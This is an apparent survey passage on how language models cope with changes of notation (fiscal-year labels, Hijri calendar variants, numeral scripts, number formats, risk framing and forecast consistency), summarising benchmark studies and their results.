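One question asked for a company's revenue in the year to March 2023. The agent requested "2023FY", naming the year after its end. The database names years after their start, so it stores that one as "2022FY", and the agent got figures for the wrong twelve months. It's hard to call this a reasoning failure, because both conventions exist and the tool's description did not make clear which one applied. Kim and Huang, who work for the company behind the database, also blame the labels. Confusion about periods, including this kind, accounted for 29 of Claude Opus 4.5's 46 errors.

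Mistakes about quarters are easier to attribute to the agent. Smith & Wesson's financial year ends in April, so its fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 ended in April 2015. The common error was to look up October to December 2015 instead.

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on US company filings. Accuracy fell by 18.6% when questions followed one company over several years instead of staying within a single document. Models confused years more often, among other errors, but the result doesn't separate the effect of fiscal-year labels from whatever else makes such questions harder.

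The grading rules of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents build financial spreadsheets, require an agent to follow the company's real fiscal year. If the task doesn't specify one, the rules sensibly let the agent assume the calendar year, as long as it states the assumption.

### Hijri dates with more than one right answer

Traditionally, a Hijri month begins when someone sees the new crescent after sunset on the 29th day of the old one. If nobody does, the old month runs to 30 days. Weather, location and the rules for accepting a sighting vary, so countries can start the same month a day apart. Ramadan 1445 began on 11 March 2024 in Saudi Arabia and on 12 March in Pakistan. "1 Ramadan 1445" therefore has two correct Gregorian equivalents, and nobody can be sure what observers will report for a future month.

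Islamic calendars that are calculated in advance don't always agree on the date. Saudi Arabia's official Umm al-Qura calendar sets its months using astronomical calculations for Mecca. The arithmetical calendar uses a fixed pattern instead of the Moon's actual position. It alternates months of 30 and 29 days and adds a day to the last month in 11 of every 30 years. The two often match, but 1 July 2025 is 6 Muharram 1447 in the Umm al-Qura calendar and 5 Muharram in the arithmetical one.

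*SPAN* uses the arithmetical version of the Hijri calendar, so a model that gave the official Saudi date for 1 July 2025, one of its test dates, would be marked wrong. MultiTempBench takes its Hijri dates from a software library that follows Umm al-Qura, so the same answer could be right in one test and wrong in the other. Hijri questions make up only about a fifth of *SPAN*, so this difference can't explain most of the low scores, but it may explain some near misses.

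The simplest remedy is to name the version of the calendar in the question. "What is 6 Muharram 1447 in the Umm al-Qura calendar?" has one right answer, at least for the daytime. If a question doesn't name a version, the answer key should list the dates from every version in use. *Date Fragments* did this for ambiguous Gregorian dates. Its key for "10,000 days before 5/4/2025" accepts both 18 November 1997 and 17 December 1997, because some people read 5/4 as 5 April and others as 4 May.

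Accepting more answers for each date lets some counting errors through. A tester can catch many of these by asking about several dates and checking that one version of the calendar fits all the answers. If a model gives 6 Muharram for both 1 July and 2 July 2025, each answer is acceptable by itself, but no version of the calendar gives both days the same date.

An answer that gives a date and warns that it may be a day off locally should also get full marks. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering service about Islam that converts Hijri dates with a fixed program instead of the language model and can warn that local moon sightings may differ.

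Tests of judgment need more care, because a difference of one day can change a verdict. Suppose a permit expires at the end of the Hijri year 1446 and someone uses it on 26 June 2025. The permit has already expired under the Umm al-Qura calendar, but it is valid for one more day under the arithmetical calendar. A model could defend either verdict, so a change of verdict would be little evidence that notation affects its judgment. If the person uses the permit on 10 July, it has expired under both calendars, and a model that changes its verdict when the notation changes has made a mistake.

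## Do numeral scripts and number formats change a model's arithmetic?

When Reddy and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems rewritten in other numeral scripts, the models got most of them wrong, even though they could read most of those scripts. Rewriting a number in another script should be easier than converting a date, because usually only the shapes of the digits change. Arithmetic involves no judgment, so a wrong answer means the model misread a number, miscalculated or wrote the result incorrectly.

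### Arithmetic in 20 other scripts

Reddy and colleagues began with 500 problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They dropped 109 that no model solved in a trial run and 55 that didn't fit their number formats, which left 336. They rewrote each of these in 20 other scripts.

The study tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. The four large ones were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five were open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most of those five could read few of the scripts, so the script results here cover only the large models.

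Before the arithmetic, the models had to name each script and rewrite 30 numbers from it in Western digits. All four large models rewrote every number correctly in ten scripts, including Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Thai. Across all 20 scripts, Llama averaged about 80% and the other three about 90%. The failures were concentrated in a few scripts. Several models mistook Osmanya, a rare script for Somali, for Osage, an unrelated North American script, and Claude rewrote only 7% of the Osmanya numbers correctly. Gemini rewrote 37% of the Chinese numbers correctly and Llama 20%.

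In the arithmetic task, the instructions stayed in English and only the digits changed. Accuracy fell by an average of 66% to 87%, depending on the model. No model can have averaged more than 34% in the other scripts, whether those figures are relative drops or percentage points.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

All four models read the digits of ten scripts perfectly when asked to convert them (१७२९ to 1729, for example), so the drop in accuracy in those scripts must arise at a later step. The prompts told the models to reply with only the answer, so they had to recognise the digits, calculate and produce the result without first writing the numbers in Western digits. Models failed in a similar way when they had to state GDP in foreign currencies without writing out the conversion.

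The models also had to answer in the script of the question. The translation task did not test whether they could write Khmer or Tamil digits, because it only asked them to convert numbers into Western ones. A model that calculated correctly but answered in Western digits got no credit, and this may have happened often. In *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test on Bengali land records, GPT-4o mini used Western digits for 97 of 107 documents, although the prompt and the expected answers used Bengali ones.

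The digits seem to be only part of the problem. Reddy and colleagues kept the digits the same but translated the operator, such as "divided by", into a language that uses the same script, and accuracy rose substantially. Telling the model the name of the script made no noticeable difference. The matching language may have prompted the model to answer in the right script, or mixing English with other digits may have lowered accuracy.

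Other studies find that reading numbers and calculating with them are separate skills. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter (2026) gave models the same multiplications as digits, words, images and audio. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, but their accuracy at multiplying often approached zero when the problems were about as large as multiplying two five-digit numbers. In *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025) tested 49 open models and found that versions specialised in maths were better at arithmetic but no better at recognising that "sixteen" means 16 or that 40 mm is 4 cm.

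### Tokens or unfamiliar digits?

Reddy and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a problem mattered. In simplified form:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b · (tokens per digit) + (a term for the script) + …

The remaining terms account for the number of digits, the operation, the prompt, and differences in model ability and problem difficulty. *Tokens per digit* is the average number of tokens the tokenizer uses for one digit.

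Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem in Western digits, which is odds of 9 to 1. The coefficient for Devanagari is −1.995, which multiplies the odds by e^−1.995, or 0.136, and lowers them to about 1.2 to 1, a 55% chance. The coefficient for tokens per digit is −0.198, so each extra token per digit multiplies the odds by 0.82. If Devanagari needs two more tokens per digit than Western digits, the chance falls to 45%.

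Models make more errors when digits are split into more tokens, but the script itself has a much larger effect. Reddy and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from a change of script a "script tax". It is smallest for Perso-Arabic and Devanagari digits, the most common after Western ones in their samples of public training text. Beyond those two, frequency explains little. Kannada digits are about 45 times rarer than Devanagari ones but have almost the same penalty. Chinese numerals have the largest penalty, possibly because they have separate signs for ten, hundred and thousand.

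The regression leaves out the worst cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five scripts, because their scores were too low to give reliable estimates.

### Points, commas and spaces

In a second experiment, the digits stayed Western and only the punctuation changed. The table shows what this experiment's regression predicts for the same imaginary problem, assuming the model has a 90% chance of solving it in the American format and that tokens per digit are equal across formats. The third column is each format's share of the numbers that Reddy and colleagues could classify in the same training text.

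| Format | Example | Share of training text | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and British | 922,436.38 | 63% | 90% |
| Space and point | 922 436.38 | 8% | 77% |
| Apostrophe and comma | 922'436,38 | 2% | 71% |
| Indian | 9,22,436.38 | 10% | 70% |
| Space and comma | 922 436,38 | 10% | 68% |
| Point and comma | 922.436,38 | 7% | 48% |

By the same calculation, changing an addition to a multiplication would lower the chance to 32%, so the type of problem can matter more than any of these formats.

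The hardest format is the one common in Germany and much of Latin America, which swaps the American roles of the point and comma. Rarity can't fully explain this, because the apostrophe format is about a third as common but reduces accuracy less. Reddy and colleagues point out that many point-separated groups of digits in training text are internet addresses, such as 192.168.100.200, which aren't used in arithmetic. Another likely reason is that models have already learned different meanings for the point and comma, whereas an apostrophe may be unfamiliar but doesn't look like a decimal marker.

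Much of the penalty comes from having to write the answer in the same format as the question. When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, most models did nearly as well as with unformatted numbers. Requiring answers to match the question's format cut the odds of success by 55%, but giving the models two worked examples more than made up for this.

Claude's and GPT-4o's remaining errors in the reversed format were mostly wrong numbers, which Reddy and colleagues class as arithmetic errors. But a model that misreads 4.359 and then adds correctly also produces a wrong number, so some of these may be reading errors.

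### What does "4.359" mean?

One of their examples in the reversed format is 922.436,38 + 4.359. In American notation, this is 922,436.38 + 4,359, which makes 926,795.38. A model that reads 4.359 as a little over four gets 922,440.739. The results differ by less than half a percent, so the mistake would be easy to miss. In a multiplication, the same misreading would give about 4 million instead of 4 billion.

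By itself, "4.359" can mean either a little over four or more than four thousand. This ambiguity arises only when a number has a single point or comma, with one to three digits before it and exactly three after it. "4.35" must be a decimal, because a thousands group has three digits. "4.359.000" must be over four million, because a number has only one decimal marker. "0.359" fits the ambiguous pattern but must be a decimal, because whole numbers aren't written with a leading zero.

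Other numbers in the question can show whether a mark separates thousands or decimals. In 922.436,38 + 4.359, the first number makes sense only if the comma marks the decimals, so a careful reader would take 4.359 to mean 4359. Context can help too, as "the rent is 1.250 euros a month" almost certainly means over a thousand. If the question gives no such clue and the answer depends on the format, the model should ask which is meant.

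Translation raises the same problem. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) had five small models translate sentences between English and German, and gave one point for a number's correct value and one for its correct format. Qwen3-4B scored 92% into German and 88% into English. The other four scored between 22% and 83%, and the three built for translation did worst.

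Scoring programs can also misread number formats. The one used in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, marked only 5 of 1,100 maths answers wrong for this reason; they were correct but used a point for thousands, as in 17.500. It also dropped the decimal comma from 3,5, turning it into 35, which could have made a wrong answer look right. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that a widely available script for scoring maths problems in several languages treats every point as a decimal marker.

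### How far the results can be trusted

The large drop across scripts applies to models that must answer immediately and in an exact format. Reddy and colleagues ruled out step-by-step reasoning and tools to isolate the effect of notation. In ordinary use, a model could first rewrite the problem in Western digits, which the large models can do for most scripts, or pass it to a calculator. Many users would also accept a correct answer in Western digits.

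The answer format a test expects can strongly affect a model's score. *ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) tested 71 models on 210 Arabic questions that involved reading numbers in Eastern Arabic or Western digits. The average score was 29% without examples and 74% with three. GPT-4o mini rose from 27% to 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29% to 99%. The examples probably showed these models what kind of answer the testers wanted, since three examples are unlikely to have taught them to read Arabic digits. Gemini's score fell to 30% when the examples also included written reasoning, which again looks like a problem with the form of its answers.

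This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly in the study by Reddy and colleagues. It had the lowest arithmetic scores in other scripts, and it was the only large model to do badly with formatted numbers even when answers in any format counted. Reddy and colleagues suggest that its digit-by-digit tokenizer contributes. But Qwen3-4B also splits numbers into single digits, and with the best prompts it did about as well as the large models. Sasaki and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3, which mostly splits numbers into single digits, and Olmo 3, which mostly splits them into groups of three, made broadly similar errors when comparing quantities.

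### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the script experiment on a model released in 2026. The closest tests use Western digits.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 77% on shorter numbers, Claude 82% and Gemini 93%. On longer numbers, their scores fell to 40%, 50% and 63%. Extended reasoning nearly removed the effect of length for Gemini, which scored 86% on shorter numbers and 85% on longer ones but used 21 times as many tokens. It might do the same for unfamiliar scripts, though Ni did not test any.

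In Atta-Duncan's test of restated word problems, the models solved 85% to 98% of problems in every version once the scoring was fixed. Most of Mistral Small 4's failures were more serious than formatting errors, because 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. These wrong answers were concentrated in two types of problem.

### How models represent a number's size

Studies of models' internal activity help explain how a model can recognise a number and still fail to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 50% to 70% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, from 2025, got 94%. The researchers also trained linear probes, the same kind of simple classifier used in the work on dates, on the small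 models' internal activity, and these identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time.

So the information was present, but the models often didn't use it in their answers. Two of them almost always chose whichever number came second.

Yuchi and colleagues also found that a single linear formula could recover a number's size from the internal activity of one model, Mistral 7B, in both ordinary and scientific notation. In simple test sentences, the typical error was 2.3%. But the formula had to be fitted to both notations. When it was fitted only to ordinary numbers, it worked much less well on scientific notation, and when it was fitted only to scientific notation, it did even worse on ordinary numbers. The way the model represents size therefore depends partly on notation.

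Two other studies reached similar conclusions by comparing digits with words:

- Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked at individual units inside models that respond most strongly to numbers of a certain size. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, a unit's responses to "17" and "seventeen" and other such pairs had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. The match was weaker in Qwen models.
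- Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that digits and number words occupy separate regions of a model's internal space but have a similar arrangement within each region. They tested only the numbers 1 to 9, in older or small models.

### When a number gains a digit

Models also seem to represent 99 and 100 as further apart than their values suggest. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distance between the internal representations of pairs of numbers in six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The study compared two formulas for predicting which pairs would be furthest apart:

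distance = |log x − log y|

distance = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits

The second formula fitted better in all six models, around 10 and around 100. It raised the correlation with the measured distances by 0.16 to 0.48 around 100, but by only 0.02 to 0.09 around 10. The gain was at most 0.04 around 150, where the number of digits stays the same, and there was none around 15. Tokenization is not the only cause, because Llama 3 uses one token each for 9 and 10 and still showed the effect.

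Changing a unit can add or remove such a boundary. Suppose a parcel weighs 98 g and the limit is 100 g. These numbers have different lengths, but in kilograms they become 0.098 and 0.100, which have the same length. A model might therefore treat the parcel as further below the limit in grams than in kilograms, and be more confident that it is allowed.

In Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between the models' internal representations of numbers, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. Four of the models chose the larger number at least 99.9% of the time, though they were somewhat more confident when one number had one digit and the other had two. The paper used whole numbers and did not compare the same quantity in two units, so any effect of changing units is an inference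 that nobody appears to have tested.

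## Do risk ratings and advice change when the same probability is written differently?

A leaflet can give the chance of liver damage from a drug as 0.5%, 5 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. A language model should rate the drug as equally risky when given any of these figures. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people react to such formats. Studies of language models have mostly varied whether the question gives the chance of success or the chance of failure instead.

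### How people react to risk formats

People generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage than as a count of people. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) review this research in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* and give the example of a 5% chance, which tends to seem less risky than "1 in 20 people". In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people expected side effects more when the likelihood was given as a count than as a percentage in three of four scenarios.

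*Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (2021) describes *ratio bias*, a tendency to pay too much attention to the top number of a ratio and too little to the bottom one. It makes "10 in 200" seem riskier than "1 in 20", and it can outweigh a real difference. In an experiment by Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it kills 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. But *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) points out that Yamagishi gave the bottom number only at the start of each session, so people may have lost track of it.

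Pighin and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked 63 patients at an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya on which the risk of malaria was either 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of the probability was 3.8 for 1 in 200 and 3.1 for 5 in 1,000. Average worry was 5.2 and 4.2, respectively. In another experiment, 3 in 48 and 10 in 160 got similar ratings, so the effect seems to depend on the "1 in" form. Savadori and Pighin report in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (2025) that people find "1 in" ratios easier to picture.

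The effect is probably smaller than it first looked. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which found no statistically significant difference. Across these and the original experiments, with 1,131 people in total, the average effect was 0.42 standard deviations.

Ratio bias therefore predicts that 5 in 1,000 will seem riskier than 1 in 200, and the 1-in-X effect predicts the reverse. *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) discusses a further effect, in which people think a threat is less likely to affect them personally when more people are exposed to it, even if they know the probability. So even if a model imitates people, it is hard to guess which version it will rate as riskier, and a test has to look for shifts in both directions.

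Units can also change how large a difference seems. A 9-year warranty is 2 years longer than a 7-year one, or 24 months longer. Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts (2011), in *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, call this the *unit effect*. In one of their experiments, people chose between an apple and a Twix chocolate bar. The apple had 782 fewer kilojoules, or 187 fewer kilocalories, and more people chose it when the labels were in kilojoules. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded people that other units exist. It also weakens when people see the options one after another instead of side by side, according to Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017), in *The role of evaluation mode*. Cadario (2016), in *Is bigger always better?*, found the same effect with the carbon emissions of cars, and highly numerate people may have been more prone to it.

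The time period used to describe a risk can also change how risky it seems. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, had 48 people rate risks from the number of deaths per day or per year. Participants rated the risks as greater when they saw yearly figures, such as "36,500 people die from cancer every year", than when they saw daily ones, such as 100 deaths every day.

### Advice when a question names success or failure

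Older chatbots were very sensitive to whether a question stated the chance of the good outcome or the bad one. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on medical cases. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the case gave survival rates, and 12% when it gave death rates. Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEVAL*, found that GPT-4o favoured a stock described as making a profit 70% of the time, but preferred the other stock when the first was described as making a loss 30% of the time. It did the same at every loss rate above zero, although the question gave no information about the other stock.

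*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) presents a much larger test, FrameBench-HPS. It has 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each scenario uses four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each worded in three ways, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

In one scenario, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The *gain wording* gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the *loss wording* gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third wording, meant to be neutral, also gives the chance of the good outcome, so the main comparison is between gain and loss. The model has to recommend yes, no or uncertain, and rate the risk of the action and its own confidence from 1 to 5.

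The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common was from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording (1,301 cases), followed by yes to uncertain (681 cases). Together these account for 92% of the changes, so when the wording changed the advice, loss wording nearly always made it more cautious.

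| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed outright | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the seven, raises the average. The other six changed their recommendation about 27% of the time.

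Loss wording raised the risk score by an average of 0.29 points. The rise shrank as the chance of success increased, from 0.54 points at 20% to 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. Scores were therefore more sensitive to the probability under loss wording, falling about 0.43 points more than under gain wording as the chance of success went from 20% to 80%.

Three human raters read 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced which. They also thought the action sounded riskier in replies to loss wording (an average rating of 3.51, against 3.24 for gain wording), and that those replies guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). They found no clear difference in how certain the replies sounded, although the models had rated their own confidence higher under loss wording. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so these averages are more reliable than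 any single rating.

Variation between runs of the same prompt explains little of the change in advice. In a follow-up with three of the models and 32 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts in a more conversational style and ran each one three times. Recommendations differed 7.1% of the time between runs of an identical prompt and 34.3% of the time between gain and loss versions, a gap of 27 percentage points. They don't report how often recommendations change when a prompt is paraphrased but keeps the gain wording, so it is unclear how much of the gap would follow from any edit to the prompt.

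The follow-up also suggests caution about ranking the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14% of the conversational comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32%, the reverse of their order in the full test.

Some of the changes may be reasonable. A user who writes that a startup has a 40% chance of failing may be more worried than one who writes that it has a 60% chance of success, and the prompts rarely make clear how much risk the user can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues didn't try stating the user's attitude to risk in both versions, but they found that giving both probabilities in every prompt removed most of the difference.

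### Choices between a sure thing and a gamble

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) did not let the models answer "uncertain". In one of their four scenarios, an outbreak threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe option saves 200 people for certain, and the risky option has a 1-in-3 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. In the loss version, the same safe option is described as 400 people dying for certain. The other scenarios involve a reserve fund, equipment in a storm and land in a wildfire.

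Six models made 11,519 choices in November 2026. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of information cards about the two options, with headings such as cost, reliability and worst case. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
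| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

All six models were less sensitive to the wording when they could read two cards, but it is hard to attribute this to the information itself. Most of the cards counted against the gamble. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so a push towards safety could only raise the rate under loss wording and narrow the gap. The cards also described outcomes both as saved and as lost, and the prompt without cards had a different format. GPT-4o mini's gap was slightly larger with four cards than with none.

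The exact wording also mattered. Without cards, the gap differed by 7 to 50 points between the original scenarios and two paraphrases, depending on the model. With cards, nearly all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the sentence that 400 people will die for certain. Its counterpart mentions the 200 who are saved but not what happens to the others, so a reader might not take the two as equivalent. The scenario also closely resembles a famous textbook problem, so the models may have learned the usual human answers to it.

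Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. But the students saw the outbreak and fund scenarios only in gain wording and the storm and wildfire scenarios only in loss wording, so the topics may explain some of the difference.

None of the six models reasoned before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in which gain and loss wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. Reasoning may help less with advice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which normally reason before answering, each changed about a third of their recommendations in FrameBench-HPS, though almost always to or from "uncertain".

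The wording of a problem can shift a model's probabilities a lot while barely changing its final choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In a classic problem of this kind, Jev chose the sure option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording, but loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 34 points. In an adapted version, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. A change in wording could therefore make software that acts on Jev's probabilities behave quite differently, even if it would hardly affect software that uses only the choice.

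### Complements are not changes of notation

An 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure are logically equivalent, but they name different outcomes. Writing 80% as "8 in 10" changes only the notation. The effects of gain and loss wording may come largely from words such as "not", "lost" and "die", which stay the same when only the notation changes. The 32.4% from FrameBench-HPS is therefore not an estimate of how often a model's advice would change between "80%" and "8 in 10", and the true figure could be far lower.

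No published study appears to test that directly, and none seems to directly test whether language models show ratio bias or the unit effect when they rate risks.

The closest work on frequencies is *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025). It tested Gemini and ChatGPT on a probability puzzle, asking them to use *natural frequencies*, counts out of an imagined total, such as 900 cases out of 1,000. ChatGPT solved the puzzle twice, once with percentages and once with 1,000 imagined cases. Gemini reached the right answer through a faulty argument and kept going back to percentages. Because the puzzle has a correct answer, it tests calculation rather than how risky something seems.

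Other studies replace numbers with words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability, and the models' answers mostly followed human norms. Medicine is harder because it gives some everyday words official meanings. On European drug labels, "rare" means a side effect affects up to 1 in 1,000 people, and "common" means up to 1 in 10. Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) reports that language models tend to repeat and amplify the public's misunderstandings of these terms. Even a model that knew the definitions could not treat "rare" as equivalent to "1 in 5,000", because the word covers a range of probabilities.

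There is some reason to suspect a unit effect in models. Sasaki and colleagues found that small models without written reasoning compare quantities partly by the bare numbers, which is also the usual explanation for the unit effect in people. Suppose a town's water has 12 µg/L of arsenic and the limit is 10 µg/L. In nanograms per litre, the reading is 12,000 and the limit is 10,000. The excess is 2 in micrograms and 2,000 in nanograms, so a model with a unit effect would rate the second version as more serious. Neither FrameBench-HPS nor the study with information cards includes a question like this.

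Researchers could test this directly with the existing scenarios from FrameBench-HPS. They could write the chance of a good outcome as 60%, 6 in 10 or 600 in 1,000, then compare how much the advice varies across these formats with how much it varies when the same prompt is repeated. Running the same scenarios with the loss wording would show whether any format effect depends on which outcome the question names.

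### Yearly and ten-year risks

Changing the period that a risk covers takes more care than changing its format. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding in any year, and a buyer plans to live there for ten years. The chance of no flood in one year is 0.99. If the years are *independent*, so that a flood in one year makes a flood in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of ten dry years is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, examine how well doctors handle the same multiplication rule. For a yearly risk p over n years, the chance of at least one flood is:

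risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A yearly risk of 1% comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, over ten years. Multiplying 1% by ten gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. A yearly risk of 10% comes to about 65% over ten years, while multiplying gives 100%.

The formula also fails if the years are not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average for the town, where a tenth of the houses have a 10% chance of flooding each year and the rest never flood. A buyer who doesn't know which kind of house they are getting still has a 1% chance of a flood in the first year, but over ten years the chance is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5%. A flood in the first year would mean the house is one of the vulnerable ones, so another flood would be more likely.

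The yearly risk must also stay the same. If it starts at 1% and grows by a tenth each year, perhaps because the sea is rising, the ten-year risk is about 15%. So "1% a year" can correspond to 6.5%, 9.6% or 15% over a decade, depending on facts missing from the yearly figure. A tester comparing a yearly risk with a ten-year one has to state in both versions that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent.

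Both versions must also cover the same length of stay in the house. If one gives a 1% yearly chance of flooding and the other a 9.6% chance over ten years, a model might reasonably rate the risk over one year in the first case and over ten in the second, and it would be right to rate the second as higher. Adding "I plan to live there for ten years" to both versions removes this difference.

Relative risks leave out even more, because they don't give the starting risk. "This drug halves your risk" is true of a fall from 20% to 10% and of a fall from 0.02% to 0.01%, and a patient might sensibly take the drug in the first case and refuse it in the second. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, visitors to the BBC's website read a story about mushrooms and a reduced risk of mild cognitive impairment. Those who saw only the relative risk made far larger errors than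 other readers when they estimated the actual risks, and 97% of them got the figures wrong. A model given only "halves your risk" also lacks the starting risk, so a test that compares its advice with and without that number changes the information as well as the notation.

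## Do forecasts change when deadlines and thresholds are restated?

Two questions about the same event must get the same probability. A tester can check this as soon as the model answers, but can't check whether the forecast was right until the event happens or the deadline passes. Nearly all forecasting questions contain a date, and many contain a threshold, so testers have plenty of notation to change.

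No published study seems to have rewritten forecasting questions in other units, currencies or calendars and compared the probabilities. Two studies come close. Bhatia and colleagues drew a third of MultiTempBench's original questions from a forecasting dataset and wrote some of the dates in Hijri or Chinese lunar form, but they marked answers as right or wrong instead of comparing probabilities. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes the date a model is supposed to treat as today, which changes the question itself. The closest evidence comes from tests that reword the whole question.

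### The paraphrase rule

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten rules that any coherent set of probabilities must obey. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. If one event implies another, it can't be the more likely of the two. The rule that matters most for notation is about paraphrases:

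if P and Q describe the same event, then F(P) = F(Q)

Here F is the forecaster, which turns a question into a probability. This is invariance again, except that any change of wording is allowed.

Some questions came from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and others were generated from news articles. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model then screened out pairs that didn't match. The forecasters answered each version separately.

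### One deadline in two calendars

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 someone asks a model how likely a new bridge is to open by noon on 6 June 2027, and it answers 60%. In another conversation, the deadline is noon on 1 Muharram 1449 in the arithmetical Hijri calendar, and it answers 50%. The two deadlines are the same moment. (Noon avoids any confusion over the Islamic day starting at sunset.)

As with the river that might rise above 5 m or 500 cm, a trader can profit by buying a $1 ticket from the model at the lower price and selling it one at the higher price:

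| | Bridge opens in time | Bridge doesn't open in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hijri ticket, bought for 50 cents | +50 cents | −50 cents |
| Gregorian ticket, sold for 60 cents | −40 cents | +60 cents |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents |

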